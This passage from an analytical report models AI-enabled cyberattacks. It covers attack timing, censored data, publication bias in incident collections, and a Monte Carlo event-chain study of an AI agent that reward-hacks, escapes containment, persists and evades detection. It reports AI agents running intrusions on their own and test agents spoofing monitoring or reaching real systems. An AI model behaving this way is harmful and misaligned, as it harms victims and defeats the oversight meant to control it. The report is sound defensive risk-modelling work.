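The larger ratio is 4.2 times the smaller one because a week has 168 hours, of which 40 are working hours. An attacker gains that factor by working through nights and weekends, which a criminal group could also do in shifts. An AI attacker can lose this advantage by stopping when its operators do, as GTG-1002's AI mostly did. Its operators mostly worked from nine to six. On that schedule, a ten-hour job started at nine in the morning would end at ten the next day, 25 hours later, and the calendar speed-up would fall from 34 to 13.

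A simulation of a race between attacker and defender should use elapsed time, because the defender's alarms keep running at night, while a model of what attacks cost should use person-hours (working hours multiplied by the number of people). Unit 42 doesn't give the number or size of the "multiple red teams", but if there were two teams of four, their effort would total 640 person-hours, 64 times one operator's ten hours. That factor applies to labour, not elapsed time.

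### An estimate is not a control

Unit 42 estimated how long people would have needed, but it gives no calculation or range. For a measured control, someone would have to time several human teams attacking a copy of the same network with the same goal.

The estimate could be too low or too high. The investigators already knew which route had worked, so they may have underestimated how long a team starting from nothing would need. But they may have counted work that a human criminal would skip, such as the 80-page security audit the agent left behind, which a red team would normally write but an extortionist has little reason to. Unit 42 also sells protection against AI-driven attacks, which is a reason to want the calculation behind the estimate, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

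An earlier Unit 42 claim, which CXO Insight ME repeats as a "100x increase in speed, powered entirely by AI", has a similar problem. Unit 42 compared its own simulated attack, which took 25 minutes, with the median of about two days in its real cases. The attackers in the real cases faced networks they had not set up, so the ratio mixes the effect of AI with the difference between a test and a real intrusion. Neither comparison can measure uplift, which is a causal effect.

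### The six-hour campaign

The September 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes an attacker, probably after money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter of 2026. Inside those systems, the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions into a group of agents that scanned other organisations' systems and collected credentials. The agents fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator.

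Accounts of the six hours differ about what they cover.

| Account | Start of the clock | End of the clock |
|---|---|---|
| ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* | The break-in to the cloud | The campaign carried out |
| CyberInsider | The start of building the operation | Its launch |
| SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) | Not stated | Thousands of credentials compromised |
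| Google's own phrase, as quoted by eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* | Not stated | The campaign completed |

The first two rows lead to different simulations. If the six hours include everything from the break-in onwards, each stage took less than six hours, and the theft may have taken one hour. If the six hours ended at the launch, the theft came afterwards and its duration has no upper bound. ITPro's reading is closer to Google's word "completed", so it is the better central case, and CyberInsider's is an alternative to test.

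The campaign also had two kinds of victim. On ITPro's reading, the organisation whose cloud the attacker took over had up to six hours to notice. The owners of the stolen credentials had only the time between the first scan of their systems and the theft, which could have been seconds. A simulation of an attack on an ordinary company should use the second interval, and six hours is only a very loose upper bound on it.

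For the same reason, averaging the six hours with Unit 42's ten would be a mistake. One figure is the length of a campaign against many organisations, and the other is the time it took to get deep into one. Attackers can also work quickly during a long campaign. Those described in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) collected logins for ten days, but they may have stolen the first within minutes.

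### Seven minutes from the first recovered command

Microsoft's description of an attack on an internet service provider gives timings from a better-defined starting point. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the attacker was querying subscriber records about seven minutes after "the first recovered command" and placed remote-control programs on three neighbouring servers within 13 minutes.

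The first recovered command may not be the first one the attacker ran. If the attacker had already been on the server for an hour by then, reaching the subscriber records took 67 minutes from first access. Seven minutes is therefore roughly a lower bound on the time from first access, whereas Unit 42's ten hours is an upper bound.

A modeller should not add the seven minutes to the 13 either, because data collection, expansion to other servers and the building of internal connections overlapped. A model that runs these stages one after another would make the attacker too slow. Microsoft linked the attack to CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform for security testing, but could not tell how the operator and the AI had divided the work, so it is unknown how much of the speed came from AI.

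### Bounds and interrupted attacks

Statisticians call such records time-to-event data and have standard methods for using durations that are only partly known, which they call censored. Let $T$ be the time to goal and $F(t)$ the probability that an attack reaches its goal within $t$ hours. For each case, the modeller writes down the probability of what the report establishes.

| What the report establishes | Contribution |
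|---|---|
| The attacker finished in under 10 hours | $F(10)$ |
| The attacker finished between 6 and 10 hours | $F(10) - F(6)$ |
| Somebody stopped the attacker at 20 hours, before the goal | $1 - F(20)$ |

Multiplying the contributions gives the likelihood, which measures how well a proposed distribution fits all the cases together. Unit 42's intrusion contributes $F(10)$, because entering it as exactly ten hours would assume more than is known. Microsoft's case contributes about $1 - F(0.12)$ (seven minutes is 0.12 hours) if the clock starts at first access. Google's case contributes $F(6)$ on ITPro's reading, but to a separate distribution for mass campaigns.

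An example with an exponential distribution shows how much the interrupted attacks matter. This distribution has one parameter, the mean $m$, and assumes that an unfinished attack is equally likely to finish in any coming hour. With Unit 42's case alone, the likelihood keeps rising as $m$ approaches zero, because an instant attack also takes less than ten hours. Now add an invented attack that a defender stopped at 20 hours:

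$$L(m) = \left(1 - e^{-10/m}\right) \times e^{-20/m}$$

The best-fitting mean is $10/\ln 1.5$, or about 25 hours. It rises to 65 hours if three attacks, rather than one, were stopped at 20 hours. The estimate depends more on the stopped attacks than on the publicized one.

Many real attacks are censored cases, meaning they were stopped before the attackers reached their goal, but the time spent on them is missing. Anthropic disrupted every operation in its September 2026 report, and its action against GTG-1002 ended work on any target that Claude was still mapping. A modeller can use those targets only by knowing how long the attackers had already spent on each. If Anthropic shut down an operation after the data had been stolen, the attack was complete, so a disrupted operation isn't necessarily a censored case.

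Some stopped attacks don't belong in a distribution of $T$. In the May edition of its tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw, which it believes they found with AI. Google's discovery of the flaw "may have prevented its use". If so, the attackers never got in, and there is no start time from which to measure $T$. Other attacks fail because the attacker gives up. The DeepSeek agent abandoned its 84 Langflow systems, and more time would probably not have helped. The usual way to model such attempts is to add a separate probability $s$ that an attack ever succeeds, so that the chance of reaching the goal within $t$ hours is $s \times F(t)$.

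The method also assumes that interruptions are unrelated to how fast an attack is. A model provider may notice the busiest accounts soonest. If so, the interrupted attacks would have been among the fastest, and the times estimated above would be too long.

### Memorable cases

Fast attacks are more likely to become reports. Suppose times to goal are exponential with a mean of 48 hours, so that 19% of successful attacks finish within ten hours. If investigators write up only those that finish within 24, the share of published attacks under ten hours is 48%. The correction is to divide each contribution by the probability that the case would have been published. For a ten-hour attack with a publication limit of $\tau$ hours, that gives

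$$\frac{F(10)}{F(\tau)}$$

If Unit 42 published its case only because it took less than ten hours, $\tau$ is 10 and the fraction equals 1 for every distribution. The report would then prove that such an attack is possible but give no information about how long attacks usually take. Nobody outside Unit 42 knows the real $\tau$, so modellers should run the simulation with and without the correction.

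### How fast intrusions are in general

Annual reports by security companies are a better source for typical times because they cover many cases, but each company measures time between different start and end events. The figures below are for 2024, from the 2025 editions of CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report*, the *M-Trends* report by Google's incident response unit Mandiant, and Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report*.

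| Company | Clock | Time in 2024 | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First machine to a second machine | Mean 48 minutes, fastest 51 seconds | Criminal intrusions, with people at the keyboard, that it observed |
| Mandiant | First access to discovery | Median 11 days; 5 days where the attacker revealed the intrusion, typically with a ransom demand | Intrusions it investigated |
| Unit 42 | First access to data theft | Median about 2 days; a quarter under 5 hours; almost a fifth under 1 hour | Incidents it responded to, more than 500 in all |

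None of these figures comes from a random sample of attacks. CrowdStrike sees companies that run its software, while Mandiant and Unit 42 see those that called for help, usually after something serious happened. Mandiant's 11-day figure also depends on how quickly victims notice an intrusion, so it reflects defenders at least as much as attackers. CrowdStrike's mean time is 56 times its fastest, so the fastest case is a poor guide to the average.

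Ten hours is not especially fast compared with Unit 42's cases. Between a quarter and a half of the 2024 intrusions reached data theft within that time, or about a third by interpolation on a logarithmic scale. The AI-driven attack was more unusual for how much it did in ten hours, using more than 50 ATT&CK techniques and taking control of several separate systems. The two-week figure is probably an estimate for all of that work. Using it as the time a human criminal needs to steal data would make the simulated human take seven times as long as the median in Unit 42's records.

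The speed-up therefore depends heavily on the baseline. It is at least 34 times against two calendar weeks, 12 times against Mandiant's five days for intrusions that the attacker revealed, and 4.8 times against Unit 42's two-day median. The last two baselines are also imperfect, because they end with a ransom demand and a data theft rather than the takeover of a company's AI services. But they are measured times, so a modeller should prefer them for the human side of a comparison.

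These baselines are not purely human either. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in September 2026 that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", as The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports. "In some capacity" includes writing a phishing email, so most of these attackers need not have used agents. If a share $a$ of the attackers in a sample did use agents, and took a mean time $A$, the mean for the others is

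$$H = \frac{B - aA}{1 - a}$$

where $B$ is the mean for the whole sample. With an invented $B$ of 48 hours, an $A$ of 10 and an $a$ of 0.3, the others took 64 hours on average, and comparing the agents with the whole sample would understate their advantage. This is a reason to prefer the 2024 figures to later ones when the baseline should represent people, since Anthropic did not detect the GTG-1002 campaign until September 2025. The price is that defences and networks have changed since then.

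### From patch to working exploit

The measures so far cover time around or after a break-in. Another interval can come before it, from the release of a software patch until an attacker has a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw the patch fixes. Anyone can look for that flaw by comparing the old code with the new, then attack systems whose owners have not yet updated.

Google's November 2026 report describes a system that automates this work, which Google's analysts named exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system compares widely used software before and after each patch, infers the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it against targets without human involvement. Stolen data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Two months earlier, according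 to SiliconANGLE, Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline in real use. Otto's account gives neither the time from patch to exploit nor a success rate, so it supports adding such an attacker to a simulation but not setting its speed.

The best-documented recent example of the time from patch to exploit involves two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Its developers released patches on 21 October 2026. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work and were probably AI-generated. SANS, a security training organisation, saw something similar with a flaw in the website software WordPress, where early attempts only tested for the weakness. Measuring the time to the first supposed exploit therefore makes the simulated attacker too fast.

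The size of this error depends on the share $w$ of exploits that work. If 300 exploits appear at an even rate over five days, one appears every 24 minutes, and the average wait for the first working one is $24/w$ minutes. That is one hour if 40% work and 40 hours if 1% do, and both shares are consistent with "most did not work". The PHP case supports Unit 42's claim that "the patch window has collapsed" more clearly for attempts than for working exploits.

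The delay between a patch and the first attempts to exploit the flaw can also be negative. According to OffSeq, Amazon's cloud division detected attempts to exploit the PHP flaws from 17 October, four days before the patch. A simulation that draws the delay only from positive values can't produce such a case. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* gives a different interval, the two weeks that AI-assisted researchers took to turn a two-year-old bug into working exploits without working from a patch.

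In a simulation, the delays belong in sequence. If $D$ is the time from patch to working exploit and $W$ is the further wait until the attacker reaches a particular company, the data theft comes at

$$D + W + T$$

after the patch. A company that installs the patch before $D + W$ has passed closes this route, however small $T$ is. If the modeller enters the "days" of the PHP exploits as $T$ by mistake, the simulated attacker spends days inside the network, and the defender gets far more time to detect the intrusion than Unit 42's victim had.

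## Collections of incident reports: how often attacks happen

Attack speeds, success rates and times to goal describe what happens once an attack has started. To estimate losses per year, a simulation also needs the number of attacks per year and the mix of attackers behind them. A single incident report can't provide either, because it usually covers only one operation. Several projects now collect hundreds of reports, but their totals are unreliable as attack frequencies because the number of published reports can double while the number of attacks stays the same.

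### What one entry counts

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public dataset built by the security writer Daniel Miessler, is the collection closest to a modeller's needs. It covers cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or plausibly did. On 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries: 5 from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. AI ran the attack on its own in 25 entries, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and assisted a person in 197.

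Each entry is one operation, of any size, that a model provider, security firm, government or news outlet has made public. A campaign against hundreds of companies therefore counts the same as one phone call with a cloned voice. The entries include a fake kidnapping and a romance scam that used AI-made pictures of Brad Pitt. Anyone simulating network intrusions has to remove such cases first.

The dataset grades each entry by the strength of the evidence that the attackers used AI. For the 146 "confirmed" entries, the model provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says the attackers used AI and has direct evidence, such as usage records or recovered prompts. For the 110 "strong" entries, a credible firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as code that a language model seems to have written. The other 33 are "suspected" because the evidence is thin, second-hand or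 only the attacker's own claim. Even in a "confirmed" entry, the share of the attack that the AI carried out may be unconfirmed.

The totals also change as the curators revise their collections. In the 18 November newsletter *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) gives 286 entries instead of 289 and warns that the collection has "definitely missed some and gotten some wrong". A modeller should therefore record which version of a collection each total comes from.

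*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection with more detailed counting rules. The search covered 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates, which became 487 records after 115 duplicates were merged. A campaign gets one record however many victims it had. A software weakness and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question of harm. Only 110 of the records are attacks or attempts seen in real use. The rest are 199 weaknesses that researchers or companies disclosed, 92 failures with no attacker, and 86 research demonstrations. The registry excludes deepfakes, which Miessler's dataset includes, so adding the two totals would be meaningless.

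Even a perfect count of operations would not be the frequency that a simulation of one company needs. If $N$ operations a year each attack $m$ organisations on average, and there are $K$ organisations that could be attacked, the expected number of attacks on each is

$$\lambda = \frac{N \times m}{K}$$

The average $m$ depends heavily on the largest operations. If 176 operations attack three organisations each and one attacks 19,000, the average is about 110. Leaving out that one operation lowers it to three.

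### Four steps from an attack to an entry

Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, compares unseen cyberattacks to missing records of war casualties. Researchers, Oppenheimer writes, have usually either ignored the missing attacks or assumed that the reported ones represent them. The alternative is to model the steps by which an attack becomes public. For AI-enabled attacks, the published count is

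$$C = N \times d \times r \times p$$

where $N$ is the number of attacks, $d$ is the chance that somebody detects an attack, $r$ is the chance that the investigators recognise the use of AI in a detected attack, and $p$ is the chance that a recognised case is published and reaches the collection. Selection is the combined effect of the last three factors.

Entries rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in 2026, a factor of 2.2. The table shows several ways to produce that rise, starting from invented values for 2025.

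| Explanation | Attacks | Detected | AI use recognised | Published | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 2025 | 5,000 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 80 |
| More attacks | 11,060 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 177 |
| Better detection | 5,000 | 88.5% | 20% | 20% | 177 |
| Better recognition of AI | 5,000 | 40% | 44.25% | 20% | 177 |
| More publication | 5,000 | 40% | 20% | 44.25% | 177 |
| All four up by 22% | 6,100 | 48.8% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 177 |
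| Fewer attacks, the rest up by about 40% | 4,000 | 56.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 177 |

In the last row, the number of attacks falls by a fifth while the number of entries more than doubles. The entry counts alone would prove a rise in attacks only if the collection had captured more than 45% (80/177) of all AI-enabled attacks in 2025. There would then have been fewer than 177 attacks that year, compared with at least 177 since, assuming every entry is genuine. Nobody has shown that the collection captures close to that share.

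The comparison is also between a full year and only 321 days of 2026. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 201 entries, and firms will publish reports of some of that year's attacks later.

There is some evidence that each factor has changed. The evidence on detection and publication comes mainly from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

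One company's decision to publish can also change a year's total. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm, and Malpedia, a research library on malware, lists 37 group labels in its entry for the report. Not all of these labels relate to cyberattacks, but if they all did and each became an entry for 2026, this one report would account for 38% of the increase of 97 entries.

Investigators have probably also become better at recognizing AI use in attacks, because those who have read about AI agents know what to look for. The spread of attack tools, discussed below, is evidence that attacks themselves have increased.

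### The share in which AI did attack work

The dataset records AI doing some of the attack work, autonomously or semi-autonomously, in none of the 27 entries from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45%). The 95% confidence intervals for the last two shares are about 10–26% and 38–52%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase from 2025 to 2026.

A share is less sensitive to selection than a count in one respect. If firms published twice as many cases of every kind, the count would double but the share would stay the same. What matters is whether one kind of attack has a better chance of becoming an entry than the other. Let $N_A$ be the number of attacks in which AI did attack work and $N_B$ the number in which it only assisted, and let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be their chances of becoming entries. The ratio of published cases is

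$$\frac{C_A}{C_B} = \frac{N_A}{N_B} \times \frac{s_A}{s_B}$$

This ratio was 13/67, or 0.19, in 2025 and 79/98, or 0.81, in 2026. If the real mix of attacks did not change, $s_A/s_B$ must have risen by a factor of 4.2. If AI did attack work in 10% of AI-enabled attacks in both years, those attacks were about 1.7 times as likely as the others to become entries in 2025, and 7.3 times as likely in 2026.

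A change that large is possible. After the GTG-1002 report in November 2025, attacks run by AI became news, while AI-written phishing emails became too ordinary to write up. Reports may also have become more detailed, so a curator could label a case "semi-autonomous" that would earlier have looked like assistance. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Guru and colleagues saw attackers move towards work inside victims' networks during their study period, and published cases of assistance alone also increased, from 67 to 98. The shares are good evidence of the direction of change, but it would be a mistake to use 16% and 45% as the true mix in two years of a simulation.

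Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern, but it disappeared when they adjusted for the type of record. In their main sample, 8% of the records about AI assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But most of the assistant records were disclosed weaknesses and research demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone. When they reweighted their full catalogue to give every level of autonomy the same mix of record types, the shares involving real harm were 42% for assistants, 41% for systems that ask for approval, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

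### How many sources are independent

Of the 289 entries in Miessler's dataset, 57 have two or more independent publishers and 201 have one. The other 31 are known only through an incident database. For most entries, then, an error by one publisher would also be an error in the count.

Counting articles requires the same care, because much of the coverage of GTG-1002 repeats Anthropic's report. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists 34 reports on that campaign under a single incident, and the database's entry includes stories from The Guardian and The New York Times. Treating each report as a separate attack would count the campaign 34 times.

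A modeller can test how much a result depends on a few publishers by removing them one at a time. Kumar and colleagues did this for the share of records with real harm, which was 24% in their main sample (81 of 336). The share rose to 31% without the largest source, a single research website, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. The ordinary 95% interval was only 20–29%, but it widened to 15–38% when they resampled whole sources instead of single records.

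### Which attacks go missing

Collections of incident reports are most likely to omit stealthy attacks, but even well-documented attacks can escape notice. Anthropic reviewed its own safety tests and reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. *Anthropic Finds 4th Claude AI Hacking Incident Missed in Earlier Review* (Waqas, 2026) reports that the company later found a fourth. Anthropic had transcripts of the tests. A company with only partial logs, facing an intruder who deletes some of them, will presumably miss more.

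Known incidents may also stay private. Irregular, the firm that ran the tests behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, declined to say whether the same problem had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). There may have been no others, but a collection of incident reports can't record whether there were.

Attacks that use local models, which attackers run on their own machines, are another gap. No provider can see the prompts, so investigators must infer the use of AI from what the attacker leaves behind. AhnLab's *Spread and Evolution of AI-Based Hacking Tools* describes a market in which free open-source tools circulate alongside paid subscriptions. The dataset names the model in only 119 of its 289 entries. Those names are a poor guide to which models attackers prefer, because a provider that investigates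 misuse and publishes the results makes its own model appear more often.

Internet scans are another way to estimate how common such tools are. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers counted 8,427 publicly visible control consoles for ARTEX, an AI attack framework, between 1 June and 24 November 2026. ARTEX runs on the attacker's server and leaves no program of its own on the victim's machine, but some attackers may use it with a commercial model, whose provider could notice them.

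Like the dataset, the console count is not a count of attacks. Researchers and authorised testers run many of the consoles, and a console that moves to a new address counts twice. But if only 1% of the consoles had each supported one criminal operation, that would be 84 operations with this one tool, nearly half of the dataset's total for 2026. At 10%, it would be 843.

Published cases also differ from the misuse that providers see every day. WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that its September report covers the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". The 832 banned accounts are closer to typical, although Guru and colleagues chose them because enough detail was available. Only 54 of them (6.5%) used the model to move from one system to another inside a network. Most used it to prepare, for instance by writing malicious software. The number of attackers may be lower than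 832, because one person can hold several accounts and a banned account may not have been used in an attack.

### Bias in commercial threat reports

The best measurements of publication bias predate AI agents. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue that security firms publish reports largely to advertise paid services. They used public statements, earlier research and an interview with a threat researcher to derive three features that make an attack more likely to appear in a report: an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker. Attacks on charities, journalists and activists often lack at least two of these features, and such victims can seldom pay for protection.

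To test the argument, they collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 by commercial firms and 71 by independent research centres. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. The commercial reports attributed 35 of 40 campaigns against civil society (88%) to China, Russia or Iran. The independent reports attributed six campaigns to those three countries and eleven to other governments, such as Ethiopia and Mexico.

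The 13% alone doesn't prove underreporting, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. A case study of APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, gives better evidence. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in one investigation of the group's phishing campaigns and 36% in another, but only 15 of 57 commercial reports on the group (26%) mentioned civil society at all.

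These similar percentages measure different things. If each report covered one randomly chosen target, we would expect a figure of about 26%. If each covered 20 independently chosen targets, of which 21% on average belonged to civil society, more than 99% of reports would include at least one civil society target. The evidence of omission is therefore stronger if a typical report covers many targets.

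Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay acknowledge that the independent centres have their own bias towards civil society. Their comparison therefore can't establish the true mix of attackers, but it does show that commercial reports leave out attacks that other investigators can find. These omissions harm more than the victims who can't pay, as Cybersecurity Dive points out, because larger companies depend on small suppliers.

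National interests may also distort the mix of attacks in a collection. In *The rise of responsible behavior*, Yoffe, Matania and Sommer study how Western security companies report on Western attackers, and describe the companies as balancing commercial interests against national security. A collection that relies on such companies may contain too few Western operations.

Inclusion rules also affect the counts. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) deliberately omits many criminal ransomware attacks on businesses, but since February 2023 it has covered every incident against critical infrastructure, whoever was responsible. A modeller who took the ratio of state to criminal attacks from EuRepoC would therefore be reproducing its editors' choices about what to include, and a rise in recorded incidents after that date could reflect the new rule.

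### What a biased collection can still establish

These collections are useful despite selection, because one well-documented case, even an unrepresentative one, is enough to show that a kind of attacker exists. Anthropic's September report, as CyberScoop describes it, includes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign, Chinese undergraduates who developed exploits, and criminals affiliated with the group ShinyHunters. A simulation can include all three types of attacker, labelling the types "reported" and their relative frequencies "assumed".

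A collection also gives a minimum number of attacks. If the grades are right and no operation appears twice, the 146 confirmed entries mean that there have been at least 146 AI-enabled operations since 2023. Suppose a defensive measure would pay for itself at 30 operations a year, and the modeller can count 50 confirmed operations of the relevant kind in one year. The count is already above the break-even point, and undetected attacks can only strengthen the case for the measure. If the break-even point is 5,000 operations a year, the collection can't show whether the measure would pay for itself.

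The possible range for the attacker mix widens quickly as the number of unpublished attacks grows. If there were 400 AI-enabled attacks in 2026 up to 17 November, 177 were published and 223 were not. AI did attack work in 79 of the published attacks, so the share of all 400 in which it did so could be anything from 20% (79/400), if it did none in the unpublished attacks, to 76% (302/400), if it did some in all of them. With 2,000 attacks, the range would be 4% to 95%.

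### Estimating and reducing the gap

Overlap between publishers can help to estimate how many attacks are missing. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, by catching and marking some and then seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If one publisher reports $n_1$ attacks, another reports $n_2$, and $m_{12}$ appear in both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m_{12}}$$

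With 60 attacks on one publisher's list, 40 on the other's and 12 on both, the estimated total is 200 attacks. The two publishers found 88 between them, so about 112 are on neither list.

This estimate works only if appearing in one list doesn't change an attack's chance of appearing in the other. If six of the 12 shared cases are in the second list only because its publisher followed up the first one's report, the lists to compare have 60 and 34 cases, with six in both, and the estimate rises to 340. The estimate can also be too high, because publishers who want something new may avoid each other's cases, and a model provider and a security firm may watch different attackers. Both reduce the overlap. The estimate also leaves out attacks that neither publisher could ever see, so Kumar and colleagues warn that duplicate reports can't be used to work out how many events nobody disclosed or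 found.

Mandatory reporting would address publication more directly. *Position* (2024), which proposes a common way to describe AI security incidents, notes that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents to the European AI Office and national authorities. The paper mainly covers attacks on AI systems, and it is less clear that such a duty would apply when an attacker uses AI to break into an ordinary company.

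Such a duty would raise $p$ but not $d$ or $r$, since a victim can't report an attack it hasn't noticed or AI use it hasn't recognised. It would also distort the trend in reported attacks. If $p$ rose from 20% to 90%, the count would grow 4.5-fold with no extra attacks. Kumar and colleagues point to precedents for both problems. A public database of data breaches carries a warning that disclosure laws skew its sources, and NASA says that reports to its voluntary aviation reporting system can't establish total frequency or a stable trend.

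Random sampling would be an easier improvement for model providers. A provider could draw 200 accounts at random from all those it banned for cyber misuse, investigate each one and publish the share of each type of attacker and activity. With 200 accounts, the margin of error on any share would be at most about seven percentage points. The results would cover only the misuse that the provider had detected, but they would no longer depend on which cases were most interesting to write about.

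## A Monte Carlo study based on the Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face intrusion is a single case, but it is well documented, and by September 2026 it had become the basis for a Monte Carlo simulation. In *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) ask which security controls make such an incident less likely. Their model takes its structure from the intrusion, but they chose all of its numbers themselves. They published their equations in full, so a reader can work out how much each result depends on those choices.

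### Five stages in a row

The model is an event chain, a stage model of the kind described earlier. Safety engineers have used such chains for decades. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors was the first large-scale use of event trees. An event tree starts from an initial failure and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. Ozer and colleagues follow one path through such a tree.

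In their chain, an AI agent first commits reward hacking, meaning that it raises its score by a prohibited shortcut. It then escapes containment, obtains usable access such as credentials, keeps that access long enough to act, and goes undetected until it has affected somebody outside. The chance of an incident in one run is

$$P = p_{\text{hack}} \times p_{\text{escape}} \times p_{\text{access}} \times p_{\text{persist}} \times p_{\text{undetected}}$$

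Each probability depends on inputs between 0 and 1, such as the agent's capability or the weakness of a control. For containment escape, the model computes a score

$$x = -2.2 + 2.1 \times \text{capability} + 1.4 \times \text{isolation weakness}$$

and turns it into a probability with the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. An average capability of 0.625 and an average isolation weakness of 0.714 give a score of about 0.11 and a probability of 53%.

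The other stages work the same way. The last two columns below come from putting average inputs into the published equations.

| Stage | Intercept | Inputs and slopes | Weak controls | Layered controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −3.0 | Capability 1.7, reward pressure 1.3, task difficulty 1.1 | 36% | 36% |
| Containment escape | −2.2 | Capability 2.1, isolation weakness 1.4 | 53% | 35% |
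| Usable access | −2.5 | Capability 1.7, credential weakness 1.8 | 46% | 25% |
| Persistence | −2.4 | Capability 1.4, monitoring weakness 1.1 | 32% | 21% |
| Detection failure | −1.4 | Monitoring weakness 2.3, authorisation weakness 1.2 | 75% | 33% |
| All five | | | 2.1% | 0.23% |

The full simulation gives 2.5% for weak controls instead of 2.1%, mainly because capability enters four of the five equations. A very capable agent is more likely to succeed at all four stages, and runs with such agents add more incidents than runs with less capable agents remove.

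### What came from the incident

The stages and their order come from the public record and count as inferred under the labels used earlier. Every number is assumed. Ozer and colleagues set capability, reward pressure and task difficulty above the midpoint on average because the incident involved capable agents on difficult, heavily scored tasks. But the incident gives no reason to prefer an average capability of 0.625 to one of 0.8. The capability scale also has no unit, so nobody could check either value by measuring an agent.

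Ozer and colleagues misstate one figure from the incident. They write that agents which tried to conceal their actions succeeded in about 7% of attempts, but METR found successful spoofing in roughly 7% of all the transcripts it evaluated, including those in which the agent had not tried. METR also found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering. If only that 20% had tried, about a third of them would have succeeded. The error does not affect the results because the equations do not use the figure.

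The detection stage fits the record poorly. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The failure at that point was in the response. If monitoring detects a share $d$ of incidents and staff stop a share $a$ of those, the chance that an incident continues is $1 - d \times a$. With $d$ at 90% and $a$ at 50%, it is 55%. Raising $d$ to 99% lowers it only to about 50%, while raising $a$ to 90% lowers it to 19%. A model without $a$ can therefore overstate how much monitoring tools reduce the risk.

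### The four configurations

Ozer and colleagues simulated four sets of controls, running each 100,000 times. They drew the strength of every control from a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a+b), so the Beta(2,5) they used for weak controls averages 0.29, while the Beta(7,2) and Beta(8,2) they used for strong controls average 0.78 and 0.80. They drew the agent's capability from Beta(5,3), and reward pressure and task difficulty from Beta(4,3).

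| Configuration | Strong controls | Incidents | Rate | Printed 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | None | 2,498 | 2.498% | 2.401–2.595% |
| Network isolation only | Isolation, Beta(7,2) | 1,868 | 1.868% | 1.784–1.952% |
| Monitoring only | Monitoring, Beta(7,2) | 1,093 | 1.093% | 1.029–1.157% |
| Layered controls | All four, Beta(8,2) | 301 | 0.301% | 0.267–0.335% |

The intervals look precise, but they measure only simulation noise, the luck of the random draws. For a rate $\hat p$ from $N$ runs, the usual interval is

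$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

The interval depends only on the simulated rate and the number of runs. With ten million runs instead of 100,000, the interval for weak controls would shrink to about a tenth of its width, but the extra runs would add no information about AI agents. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and write that the absolute percentages have meaning only within the model.

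Monitoring alone did better than isolation alone partly because monitoring appears in two of the study's equations and isolation appears in one. The study did not include a configuration with only strong credentials, but at average inputs its equations imply that this would leave a little under 60% of the risk under weak controls, between the results for monitoring and isolation.

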